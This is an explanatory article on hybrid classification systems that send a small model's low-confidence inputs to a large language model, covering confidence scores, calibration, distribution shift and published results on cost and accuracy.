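# Hybrid systems that pass a small model's uncertain cases to a large language model: reliability gains and failures

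## What is an uncertainty-gated hybrid?

An uncertainty-gated hybrid is a system that sorts inputs into categories using a small, cheap model and a large language model (LLM), a much more expensive general-purpose text model. The small model labels every input and estimates how likely each label is to be right. If the estimate meets a threshold, the system returns the label. Otherwise, it sends the input to the LLM and returns the LLM's answer. This step is called escalation, though many papers call it "deferral" or "routing". Engineers have built such hybrids to recognise what a customer wants, label emotions in dialogue and catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

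### One message, step by step

When a mattress shop's chatbot receives the message "The zip on my cover broke, can you send a new one?", it has to assign the message to one of a fixed list of intents, such as *warranty claim*, *return* or *order status*, before it can reply. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid for this job, built around a classifier that already handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day.

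Their small model is DistilBERT, a compact network that turns text into numbers. Its makers trained it on a large body of general text. Zaera and colleagues then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued training it on a much smaller set of examples from the task, each labeled with the correct intent.

The fine-tuned model computes a raw score for every intent on the list. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose the message about the zip gets 0.48 for *warranty claim*, 0.33 for *return*, 0.11 for *spare parts* and smaller probabilities for the rest. The predicted label is *warranty claim*, and the simplest measure of confidence is its softmax probability, 0.48. With a threshold of 0.7, the gate escalates this message, but the small model handles "Where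 is my order?", which scores 0.97. Zaera and colleagues use a different measure, which increases as a message looks less like the training data.

Systems differ in what they give the LLM. Udayagiri, Chouhan and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an LLM*, label emotions in conversations. They give the LLM the utterance with a few preceding turns and let it pick any label. Zaera and colleagues give it descriptions of the three intents the small model rates most likely, plus the option "out of scope" for a message that fits none of them. They trained their LLM, Llama 3.1-8B, to use that option without any real out-of-scope messages. From each training message, they made one example with the small model's candidates and the correct intent as the answer, and another with three wrong intents and "out of scope" as the answer.

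A shortlist keeps the prompt short, but the LLM can't choose the correct intent if the small model ranked it fourth and the list left it out. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) eases this limit by varying the list's length. It takes the smallest set of top intents whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen target. With a target of 0.9, the zip message would get three candidates (0.48 + 0.33 + 0.11 = 0.92), and a message whose probabilities were spread more evenly would get more.

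An LLM's reply may contain no usable label. For example, it might say that the message sounds like a return but could also be a warranty claim. In the system of Udayagiri and colleagues, if the program cannot parse the reply, it uses the small model's label. The customer then gets the answer that the gate had flagged as uncertain, after the added expense and delay of an LLM call. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, describes a system that retries up to three times when a reply breaks the required format. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), on a question-answering system for Islamic texts, describes the reverse order, in which the LLM classifies first and a cheap classifier takes over when the LLM's confidence is below 0.5 or its output is malformed.

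### The gate as a formula

Write *c(x)* for the small model's confidence on input *x*, and τ for the threshold. In the form that Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, use, the rule is:

```
answer(x) = small(x)   if c(x) ≥ τ
            LLM(x)     otherwise
```

Some systems compute an uncertainty score instead of a confidence score. It should be high when the small model is likely to be wrong, so the system escalates when the score exceeds τ. With either kind of score, moving τ changes the escalation rate, the share of inputs that reach the LLM. A confidence threshold of 0 leaves every input with the small model, and a threshold of 1 sends almost every input to the LLM.

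The escalation rate *e* fixes the bill. Since the small model runs on every input, the average cost per input is

```
cost = cost of small model + e × cost of LLM
```

Rabanser and colleagues consider a small model that uses a fifth as much compute as the LLM. Escalating every case to the LLM then takes 1.2 times as much compute as using the LLM alone, and escalating none takes 0.2 times as much. This hybrid therefore saves compute only if it escalates fewer than 80% of cases.

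Accuracy depends on which inputs the gate escalates, as well as on the escalation rate. At a given rate, a gate gains the most accuracy by escalating only inputs the small model got wrong, and gains none by escalating only inputs it got right. Rabanser and colleagues make this argument assuming that the LLM never errs where the small model is right. Without that assumption, escalation can also lower accuracy. A case is rescued when the LLM corrects a wrong label and broken when the LLM replaces a right label with a wrong one.

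Yes/no tasks allow a finer rule. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, concerns a filter that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. The small model there is a probe, a light classifier that takes as its input the internal activations of an LLM. It outputs a single score *s(x)*, high for a suspected attack, and two thresholds cut the scale into three parts:

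```
answer(x) = no        if s(x) < t₀
            yes       if s(x) > t₁
            LLM(x)    otherwise
```

The system calls the LLM only for scores in the middle band. If the score is a probability and the band is centred on 0.5, this is the same as the one-threshold rule, with t₀ = 1 − τ and t₁ = τ. Setting the two thresholds separately is useful because a false alarm and a missed attack are rarely equally harmful, so the sensible band may be lopsided. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also points out that the probabilities probes output are somewhat miscalibrated, and that the score at which a probe errs most often can differ from 0.5.

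### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can be judged on calibration and discrimination, and a gate depends mostly on discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

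A model that is right on 80% of its inputs and assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model instead assigns 0.99 to every right answer and 0.97 to every wrong one, a threshold of 0.98 separates them perfectly, even though the model is badly overconfident about its errors.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis on models that may decline to answer, proves the general result that a correction cannot fix ranking errors if it changes the scores but keeps their order. In a gate, the same inputs therefore rank lowest before and after such a correction, and only the threshold that cuts them off changes.

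Calibration still matters when choosing the threshold, because with calibrated scores, answers just above τ = 0.9 are right nine times in ten. An underconfident small model causes unnecessary LLM calls on inputs it had already labeled correctly, while an overconfident one keeps some wrong labels. A wrong label that the small model gives with high confidence is a confident error. It passes the gate, so the LLM never receives the input, and improving the LLM cannot fix the error.

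### When the inputs change

A small model learns from a fixed set of past examples, and later inputs may differ from them. This difference is called a distribution shift. Text is especially prone to such shifts because, as Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift*, people keep finding new topics.

The mattress shop may start selling dog beds, or customers may start dictating messages that the speech recogniser garbles. In both cases the wording changes but the correct label for any given message stays the same, so a broken zip is still a warranty claim. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) uses the term for noise, deliberate tampering and natural changes of source, such as a move from film reviews to product reviews.

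After a faulty production run, warranty claims might rise from 2% of messages to 30%. This is label shift: the proportions of each kind of message change, but the wording within each kind does not. This shift can change the escalation rate even if neither model is at fault, because some intents are harder to recognise than others.

The shop could also decide that broken zips now belong under *spare parts*. The right answer to the same message would then change, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists as concept shift.

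Out-of-scope inputs, such as a job application sent to the shop's chatbot, fit no class on the list. They can make up most of the traffic. In a public test set of messages to an online gaming company, which Zaera and colleagues used, about 68% were out of scope. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, counts unseen classes as a form of covariate shift. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, treats the two as separate, which is more useful for a gated system. The small model might still find the correct label for a dog-bed message, but every label it can output for a job application is wrong. Softmax makes this worse by dividing the full 100% of probability among the known classes.

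The boundary depends on how carefully the classes are defined. According to the same audit, three studies tested classifiers on supposedly out-of-scope documents that included receipts and business cards, both of which belong to classes in the collection.

A gate therefore has to detect two kinds of input. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes ambiguous inputs, which lie between known classes, from novel ones, which lie far from all the training examples. The zip message is ambiguous, as its split probabilities show, but a novel message can still get a high probability for a single class.

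### Routers and human review

The hybrid is easy to confuse with a router, which chooses one model for each input before any model has answered. RouteLLM, a router covered in the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), learns from human votes between pairs of answers to predict whether a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question. The hybrid is what the survey calls a cascade, in which the cheap model goes first and its output helps decide whether to call another model.

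A router avoids running the small model on hard inputs, but it has to judge difficulty from the question alone and, as *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) notes, cannot revise its choice once the answer arrives. A cascade runs its first stage on every input, which adds very little computation when that stage is a classifier that runs in milliseconds, but more when it is a language model that must write out an answer.

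In the other neighbouring design, uncertain cases go to people. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) combines this design with a cascade in three tiers: a base model, a large model and a human expert. A question goes to the large model when confidence in the base model's answer is low, and to the expert when uncertainty about the confidence estimate is high at either stage. The objective also has separate penalties for computing and for each case sent to the expert.

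Fanconi and van der Schaar treat the answer from the expert tier as the truth and use it to adjust their thresholds. A system can't assume the same of the LLM tier, because an LLM's answer can be wrong.

### From rejected characters to language models

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is older than the models in these systems. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how machines that read worn or badly printed characters could achieve the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the tradeoff between the two rates. The theory did not cover what happened to a rejected character. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, passed doubtful cases to further classifiers. Their face detector ran each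 small window of an image through up to 38 classifiers of growing complexity. The first took about 60 processor instructions and could discard 60% of the windows without a face while keeping practically every face. Most windows were discarded early, and the detector handled 15 images a second on an ordinary computer of the time. This was about 15 times faster than an earlier system by Rowley and colleagues, which had already used a fast network to screen for a slower one. In the terms of the two-threshold rule, the cascade had only the lower threshold, because any stage could label a window "no face" but a window had to pass every stage to be labeled "face". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied the cascade to LLMs. Their system queries a list of LLMs one after another, and a small scoring model rates each answer until one clears its threshold. On a set of financial headlines,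 it tried two cheap models before GPT-4, which cut the cost by 80% against GPT-4 alone and raised accuracy by 1.5%.

Cost was the first reason for building these hybrids because it was the most visible obstacle. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), about 150 times the price of GPT-J, a much smaller model that Chen and colleagues included in their comparison. They estimated that a small business would pay about $21,000 a month to answer 360,000 customer questions with GPT-4, so they defined their problem as getting the best performance within a fixed budget. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also justified its hybrid for customer messages by the price and delay of calling an LLM for every message.

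Under that reasoning, the LLM is the better model and the small one is a cheap substitute. As evidence against this view accumulated, reliability became a separate reason to build hybrids. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that on about 6% of their headlines GPT-4 was wrong and a far cheaper model was right. Studies that Zaera and colleagues review found that LLMs did better when each intent had only a few training examples, while fine-tuned small models did better when examples were plentiful. If the two models fail on different inputs, a hybrid may be more accurate than either, and the LLM serves as a safeguard for messages unlike those the small model learned from. Zaera and colleagues present their system mainly as protection against unseen and ambiguous requests.

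Some later hybrids give up the saving altogether. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested small language models that answer a question several times, where disagreement among the answers can trigger escalation. The hybrid used more tokens than the small model alone in all 35 pairings of model and dataset, so the paper changes the aim of escalation from "spend less" to "spend smarter".

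## How does a small model show that it is unsure?

A classifier that picks from a fixed list already produces a score that the gate can use. A small language model writes its answer a piece at a time, so engineers must choose among several signals, and the choice matters a lot. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared signals from one such model, Gemma 3 4B, on the same thousand trivia questions. A probe on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.805, while the confidence the model stated in words reached 0.554, barely above chance (0.5).

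### Class probabilities

For a classifier, the usual scores come straight from the softmax probabilities. With p₁ for the highest probability and p₂ for the second-highest, they are:

```
top-class probability = p₁
margin                = p₁ − p₂
entropy               = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ
```

Top-class probability and margin measure confidence, while entropy measures uncertainty. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ C bits when C classes share it equally. Computing each score takes a few arithmetic operations on the classifier's output.

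With two classes, all three scores sort inputs into the same order, so the gate can use any of them. With more classes, the order can differ. Suppose one message to the mattress shop gets 0.48 for *warranty claim*, 0.47 for *return* and 0.05 for *spare parts*, while another gets 0.48 for *warranty claim* and 0.04 for each of thirteen other intents. The top-class probability is the same for both. The first message looks far more doubtful by margin (0.01 against 0.44), but the second looks more doubtful by entropy (2.92 bits against 1.24).

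If the probabilities are calibrated, two messages with a top-class probability of 48% are equally likely to be labeled correctly, and only top-class probability gives them the same score. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) criticizes this measure for ignoring the other classes, but they help only where the top probability is inaccurate.

A more serious weakness of all three scores is that they miss some of the information in the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text. The classifier's last layer multiplies the embedding by a matrix to get the raw scores, and two inputs that differ only in the part this step discards get identical raw scores. *CORE* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that any method based on raw scores will therefore miss an unfamiliar input whose raw scores are confident.

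Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a score with a perfect ordering, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a small model is right on 80% of inputs, a perfect score would let the gate keep 80% of them with no errors. Keeping 90% would give an accuracy of 0.80 / 0.90, or 89%. Real scores fall short of this, partly because of flaws in the scores and partly because some inputs are ambiguous even for an ideal classifier and some small models are too limited for the task. In the paper's experiments, rescaling the probabilities barely reduced the shortfall because it rarely changed the order. Scores that used the model's internal features or pooled several models reduced it more.

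### Distance from the training data

Distance scores use the embedding itself. Write *z* for the embedding of the new input and μₖ for the average embedding of the training examples in class *k*. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes two common versions:

```
class distance     = smallest value, over classes k, of (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)
neighbour distance = distance from z to its j-th nearest training example
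```

The matrix Σ⁻¹ corrects for embeddings varying more in some directions than in others. The small model has already computed *z*, so the only extra computation is comparing it with a handful of class averages or searching stored training examples. The reconstruction error that Zaera and colleagues use for their dialogue system is related to these scores.

A distance score can catch a job application that softmax has assigned to *order status* if the encoder places it away from the shop's usual messages. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that this may not happen, because training teaches an encoder the features that separate the known classes, and those features may not separate known inputs from unknown ones. The best distance measure also depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and the engineer doesn't know that in advance. In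 the *CORE* benchmarks, the results of feature-based scores differed more between two kinds of image network than those of any other family, so a distance score that works with one encoder may fail with another.

Distance is also the wrong tool for an ambiguous message. The message about the broken zip lies among familiar warranty claims and familiar returns, so its distance is small even though its label is doubtful. One remedy that *Know When to Abstain* lists, called SIRC, combines the two kinds of score. Writing S for how familiar the embedding looks, and *a* and *b* for constants, and taking top-class probability as the main score, its formula becomes:

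```
confidence = −(1 − p₁) × (1 + exp(−b (S − a)))
```

For a familiar input the second factor is close to 1, so the ranking depends mainly on the top-class probability, p₁. The factor is larger for unfamiliar inputs. If it reaches 11, an input with p₁ = 0.99 ranks the same as a familiar input with p₁ = 0.89. But an input with p₁ = 0.9999 ranks the same as a familiar one with p₁ = 0.9989, so the most confident errors still pass the gate.

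### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. The most common score averages their logarithms over the T tokens of the answer:

```
average log-probability = (1/T) Σ log p(token t | input and earlier tokens)
```

Perplexity, another popular score, is a rescaling of this average, so it gives the same ranking. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's distribution over possible next tokens, averaged over positions.

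These scores need no training data, but they are available only after the model has written its answer. In *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026), which tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, writing the answer took between 1.5 and 4.8 seconds on average. Average log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.71 on hard multiple-choice questions and an average of 0.78 on short-answer trivia. This was enough to make a gate useful, but far from enough to separate right answers cleanly from wrong ones.

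The same confidence score can mean different things for different kinds of output. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model at Amazon to fill in product attributes, such as weight or colour, or to reply that no valid value applies. The average log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones well for numeric attributes (AUROC 0.86) but less well for free text (0.72). When the model replied that no value applied, 75% of its right replies and 47% of its wrong ones fell in the same top score band. Mansoori and colleagues therefore set separate thresholds for different kinds of attribute.

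It is harder to tell when a very small model is unsure. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) used models with 360 million to 1 billion parameters in the experiments where escalation always took more tokens than the small model alone. In 32 of 35 pairings of models and datasets, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. The models wrote very short answers, such as "A" or "Yes", and gave each token a probability above 0.999. Mudgal set the threshold at the average entropy of correct answers, so it also fell to about zero.

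The result is a warning about short answers, but the evidence is weaker than the count of 35 suggests. The pairings contain only four different small models, because Mudgal counted a model again for each larger partner, and most cells rest on 20 to 50 questions. Some baseline scores are also far below chance. Llama 1B got 0% on a dataset where each question has two options, which suggests that the program often failed to find an answer in the output. A gate only needs to rank answers in the right order, so tiny entropies could still be useful if wrong answers had slightly larger ones, and Mudgal's comparison of averages does not settle whether they did.

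### Agreement across repeated answers

If a model's token probabilities are all close to 1, running it several times with some randomness may still reveal doubt. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Mudgal tested, groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups:

```
semantic entropy = −Σ q_c log₂ q_c      (q_c = share of samples in group c)
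```

In one of Mudgal's examples, a model answered a four-option question with D and a token entropy of 0.000. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.34, so the gate passed the question to the larger model, which correctly chose B.

Taking five samples requires running the small model five times on every input, including the easy ones. Semantic entropy also misses errors that the model repeats. Gemma 3 1B gave the same wrong answers each time, so its score stayed near zero and the gate almost never passed a case to the large model.

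Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer, using 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On difficult four-option science questions, the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave the same answer in at least 80% of 50 samples for half the questions, and half of those answers were wrong. The full-size GPT-4.1 reached that level of consistency on 77% of the questions, but 48% of those answers were wrong.

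Agreement between samples predicted correctness better on competition mathematics, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999 and samples rarely match by chance. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.52 to 0.59 on the mathematics problems, compared with 0.26 to 0.35 on the science questions without step-by-step prompting. A hybrid that sorts inputs into a few classes has a task more like the science questions, because samples can more easily match by chance.

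A variant that takes less compute needs only two runs. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) poses a multiple-choice question once as it stands and once with "I don't know" added to the options, and treats the answer as uncertain if it changes at all. The study tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and counted two kinds of failure: wrong answers kept, and right answers withheld, which a hybrid would escalate needlessly. The method cut the combined failure rate from 40.3% to 29.4%, while a threshold on token entropy cut it to 36.6%. The models rarely picked "I don't know". On one dataset, Qwen changed 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to some other choice.

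After fine-tuning, the two-run check still cut failures by about 8 percentage points, while the entropy threshold cut them by at most about 2.5 points. Fine-tuning had raised the models' token probabilities overall, which made entropy less useful for telling uncertain cases from confident ones.

### Confidence in words

The easiest signal to collect is the model's stated confidence, a number it writes next to its answer. This needs no additional runs and no access to token probabilities, which some providers withhold. But on small open models it has mostly been unreliable. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight scores across 14 datasets and eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness, whether the model gave it along with the answer or in reply to a second question. In Cacioli's test, Gemma 3 4B reported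 near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of the trivia questions and was right on 57.2%.

A related method asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" instead of a written number. The reliability of this score, often called P(True), varies by task. Chuang and colleagues found that it worked well for Phi-3.5-mini on arithmetic but failed on commonsense questions. Calibration also varies between models. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy on school science questions was 0.06 to 0.08 for the small model Phi-2, depending on the wording of the prompt, and above 0.3 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

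#### The Khan Academy study

The best evidence for stated confidence comes from newer small models. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (April 2026), Burleigh tested stated confidence on automatic grading at Khan Academy, an online education provider. High-school students had answered a mathematics problem and then explained their reasoning to a chatbot. A model had to decide from the conversation whether the student had met a grading criterion. The 1,200 conversations covered four problems and seven criteria in all, giving 2,100 yes/no decisions. Three experts also made each decision, and Burleigh treated their majority verdict as correct.

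The small model gave a brief reason, its verdict, and then the probability that the verdict was right, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Burleigh put the number last so that the model would settle on a verdict before rating it. Both models in each pair graded all 2,100 decisions, so Burleigh could simulate the gate at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. Kappa measures agreement with the experts beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because always answering "not met" would have been right on 75% of decisions.

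| Small model → large model | AUROC | Distinct confidence values | Kappa: small alone | Kappa: large alone | Kappa: hybrid | Escalated | Cost saved against large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 13 | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.802 | 7% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 36 | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.678 | 3 | 0.740 | 0.810 | 0.783 | 13% | 81% |

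The Claude hybrid came closest to a large model's accuracy at a small model's price. Haiku cost $1.64 per thousand decisions and Opus $9.49, so escalating 7% of decisions to Opus brought the cost to about $2.27. The median response time fell from 5.3 seconds to 2.1. The hybrid's kappa was 0.017 below that of Opus, a difference that could be due to chance, though the true loss could be as large as 0.039. The hybrid's kappa was only 0.019 above that of Haiku alone, because Haiku was already close to Opus.

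Burleigh attributes the 47% escalation rate of GPT-5.4 nano to underconfidence. That explanation is doubtful, because Burleigh fitted the threshold to the model's own scores. If every score had been ten points too low, the threshold would also have been ten points lower, and the same decisions would have reached GPT-5.4. More likely causes are nano's weaker ranking of cases by confidence and the wider accuracy gap between the two models.

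Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used only three different confidence values in 2,100 decisions, so a threshold could separate them in at most two places, however finely the engineer adjusted it. The best threshold in the sweep, 0.99, escalated 13% of decisions. The score contained some information, since the small model's kappa was 0.250 on those decisions and 0.828 on the rest. But the other 87% all had a confidence of 0.99 or more, including the remaining errors. The score could not distinguish those errors from the correct answers around them, and catching them would have required sending almost everything to the large model. The hybrid's kappa remained 0.026 below that of Gemini Pro, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

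The experts largely agreed on all seven criteria. On the 10% of decisions where they split two to one, Haiku's AUROC fell from 0.876 to 0.620 and Flash Lite's fell to 0.512. The study also used only one wording for the confidence question, and Burleigh recommends testing others before deploying such a system.

### Certainty copied from a teacher

A model may state the same confidence every time because of how it was trained. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) examines on-policy distillation, a method for improving a model after its main training. The model being trained, called the student, writes an answer. A teacher, here a copy of the same model that can also see a worked solution or feedback, assigns its own probabilities to each token of that answer, and training moves the student towards them. The teacher has good reason to be certain because it has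 seen the solution. The student learns to write "confidence: 1.0" too, even though it has no solution to consult in use.

After distillation, Qwen3-8B stated an average confidence of 0.996 on tasks that involve calling software tools, but it was right 67.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often the right answer had strictly higher confidence. This share fell from 0.396 to 0.085. Ties count as failures, so the low figure mostly means that right and wrong answers had the same confidence. A gate would face the same obstacle as with Flash Lite.

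The model was already overconfident before distillation. Its stated confidence averaged 0.971, but it was right 64.7% of the time. On science questions, distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy from 59 to 48 points, because accuracy rose more than confidence did, and the ranking improved slightly.

Zhang and colleagues address this by changing the confidence that the student is trained to state. During training, they sample several answers from the student without showing it the solution, and use the share that are correct as the target confidence. On the tool tasks, this lowered average confidence to 0.699, close to the accuracy of 70.6%, and raised the ranking measure to 0.555.

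Cacioli tried a similar idea on Gemma 3 4B, with mixed results. The first version trained only on questions where the model's most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Adding the questions it got wrong raised AUROC to 0.774, but accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 7.5 points. The model also stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% on almost every question. About half the questions got each value, so a gate could escalate roughly half of them or almost none.

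Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement across ten samples. That score is the number of correct answers among the ten, so calculating it requires the answer key, and no gate could use it on new inputs.

### A separately trained scorer

Engineers can train a second model to predict the small model's mistakes instead of relying on the small model's output. They run the small model on labeled examples, mark each answer right or wrong, and train a light classifier on those marks. The classifier's estimate that an answer is right becomes the confidence score. Running the classifier takes little compute, but labeling the examples takes time and money, and a classifier that uses the small model's internal activations works only if engineers can access them.

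In the benchmark by Chuang and colleagues, the scorer was a four-layer network that took the small model's activations as input. Its score was among the three best for deciding which cases to pass to the large model, along with perplexity and the score from a version of the same network trained only on the other 13 datasets.

Nguyen's scorer transferred less well than the one by Chuang and colleagues. It learned from 1,000 labeled questions, and its only input was an embedding of the question from a separate encoder. Its average AUROC was 0.662 on questions from its training dataset but 0.546 on trivia, where average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.782. Nguyen attributes the drop to the scorer having learned which topics were easy in the first dataset. The scorer by Chuang and colleagues used information about the small model's own processing and was trained on a wider range of questions.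 Either difference could explain why it transferred better.

Averaging several scores does not reliably avoid the need to choose one. For Qwen 2.5-7B, Nguyen's plain average of all the scores had an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.714 for log-probability alone, because the weak scores diluted the strong one.

### Training the small model to be less sure of its errors

Engineers who can retrain the small model can also improve the score at its source. Gatekeeper, the method that Rabanser and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a model that has already learned its task, using a loss with two parts:

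```
loss = α × L_right + (1 − α) × L_wrong

L_right = (1/N) Σ −log p(correct label)    over examples the model gets right
L_wrong = (1/N) Σ KL(p ‖ uniform)          over examples the model gets wrong
```

Here N is the number of examples in the training batch and α is a weight between 0 and 1. L_right is cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, which pushes the probability of a correct label towards 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. With C classes, KL equals log C minus the entropy, so lowering it raises the entropy of wrong predictions. With four classes, a wrong prediction of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 has a penalty of 0.96 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities flatten to 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11, even though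 the label is still wrong.

L_wrong doesn't contain the correct label, so on examples the model gets wrong, training lowers its confidence without teaching it the answer. The method re-sorts examples into right and wrong as the model changes. A low α gives more weight to L_wrong. In tests on image classifiers and language models, this improved escalation but made the small model less accurate over the whole dataset. A high α improved escalation less but kept accuracy close to the original or slightly above it. In a hybrid, some lost accuracy is tolerable if the gate escalates the affected inputs, but more escalation costs more.

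Rabanser and colleagues score a gate by the fraction of the possible gain over random escalation that it achieves, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. On two sets of school science questions, with Gemma 2B as the small model and Gemma 7B as the large one, Gatekeeper improved this score by factors of 7 and 10. Since the score can't exceed 1, the untuned models must have scored at most 0.14 and 0.10, barely better than random escalation. Telling the small model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, did not reliably help. Most comparisons were with a single untuned model, so it remains unclear how Gatekeeper would compare with a trained scorer. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) examines whether Gatekeeper holds up on corrupted images.

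### Matching the score to the model

In *MADE*, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on reports of medical-device failures, each of which can have several of 1,154 labels. They removed the most uncertain predictions step by step and measured how much the quality of the rest improved, relative to a perfect ranking. Models fine-tuned to write out the labels as text gave the most reliable uncertainty scores. Models fine-tuned with a classification layer were more accurate and gave competitive uncertainty scores. Large reasoning models were better on the rarest labels but had weak uncertainty scores, and stated confidence was unreliable.

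These results seem to conflict with Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that fine-tuning makes token entropy less useful. The form of the output may explain the difference. Their models chose one letter from a short list, as Mudgal's often did, while Agarwal and colleagues' models wrote whole labels. Mansoori and colleagues' model also writes out values, and they too found that fine-tuning made log-probability more useful.

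For a fine-tuned classifier, top-class probability is the sensible default because the classifier already produces it and other scores built on the same probabilities have no clear advantage. If out-of-scope messages are likely, a distance score is worth adding after testing it on examples of them. Gatekeeper is an option if some loss of accuracy in the small model is acceptable.

For a small generative model with open weights, average log-probability is the natural first measure of uncertainty when answers are longer than a word, with separate thresholds for different types of output. A scorer trained on the model's internal activations will probably do better if labeled examples are available. When very small models give one-letter answers, token probabilities may be almost useless as a measure of uncertainty, and running the model a second time with an extra answer option takes less compute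 than drawing five samples.

With hosted models, stated confidence is often the only signal available without extra runs. The Khan Academy results support using it with some recent small models, but the results ranged from 0.857 to 0.678 on identical decisions, so each model needs its own test. That test should include counting the distinct confidence values the model uses. The count takes a few hundred graded answers at most and would have ruled out Flash Lite before any work on thresholds.

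## When does asking the large model raise accuracy?

Escalation raises accuracy when the LLM corrects more of the small model's answers than it changes from right to wrong. Only the escalated inputs count in this comparison, so the LLM's accuracy on the whole task is not enough to show whether escalation helps.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 messages reach the mattress shop's chatbot. The small model labels 850 of them correctly, and the gate sends the 200 with the lowest confidence to the LLM. The small model had labeled 110 of those 200 correctly and 90 wrongly. The LLM corrects 50 of the 90 wrong labels and replaces 20 of the 110 correct labels with wrong ones.

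| | Small model right | Small model wrong | Hybrid right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kept | 740 | 60 | 740 |
| 200 escalated | 110 | 90 | 140 |
| All 1,000 | 850 | 150 | 880 |

Accuracy rises from 85% to 88%. With *e* for the escalation rate, the change can be written in two ways:

```
change in accuracy = (rescued − broken) / all inputs
                   = e × (LLM accuracy − small-model accuracy)   on escalated inputs
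```

The first line gives (50 − 20) / 1,000 and the second gives 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.55), both of which equal 3 percentage points. If the LLM had been right on fewer than 110 of the 200 escalated messages, the system would have been less accurate than the small model alone.

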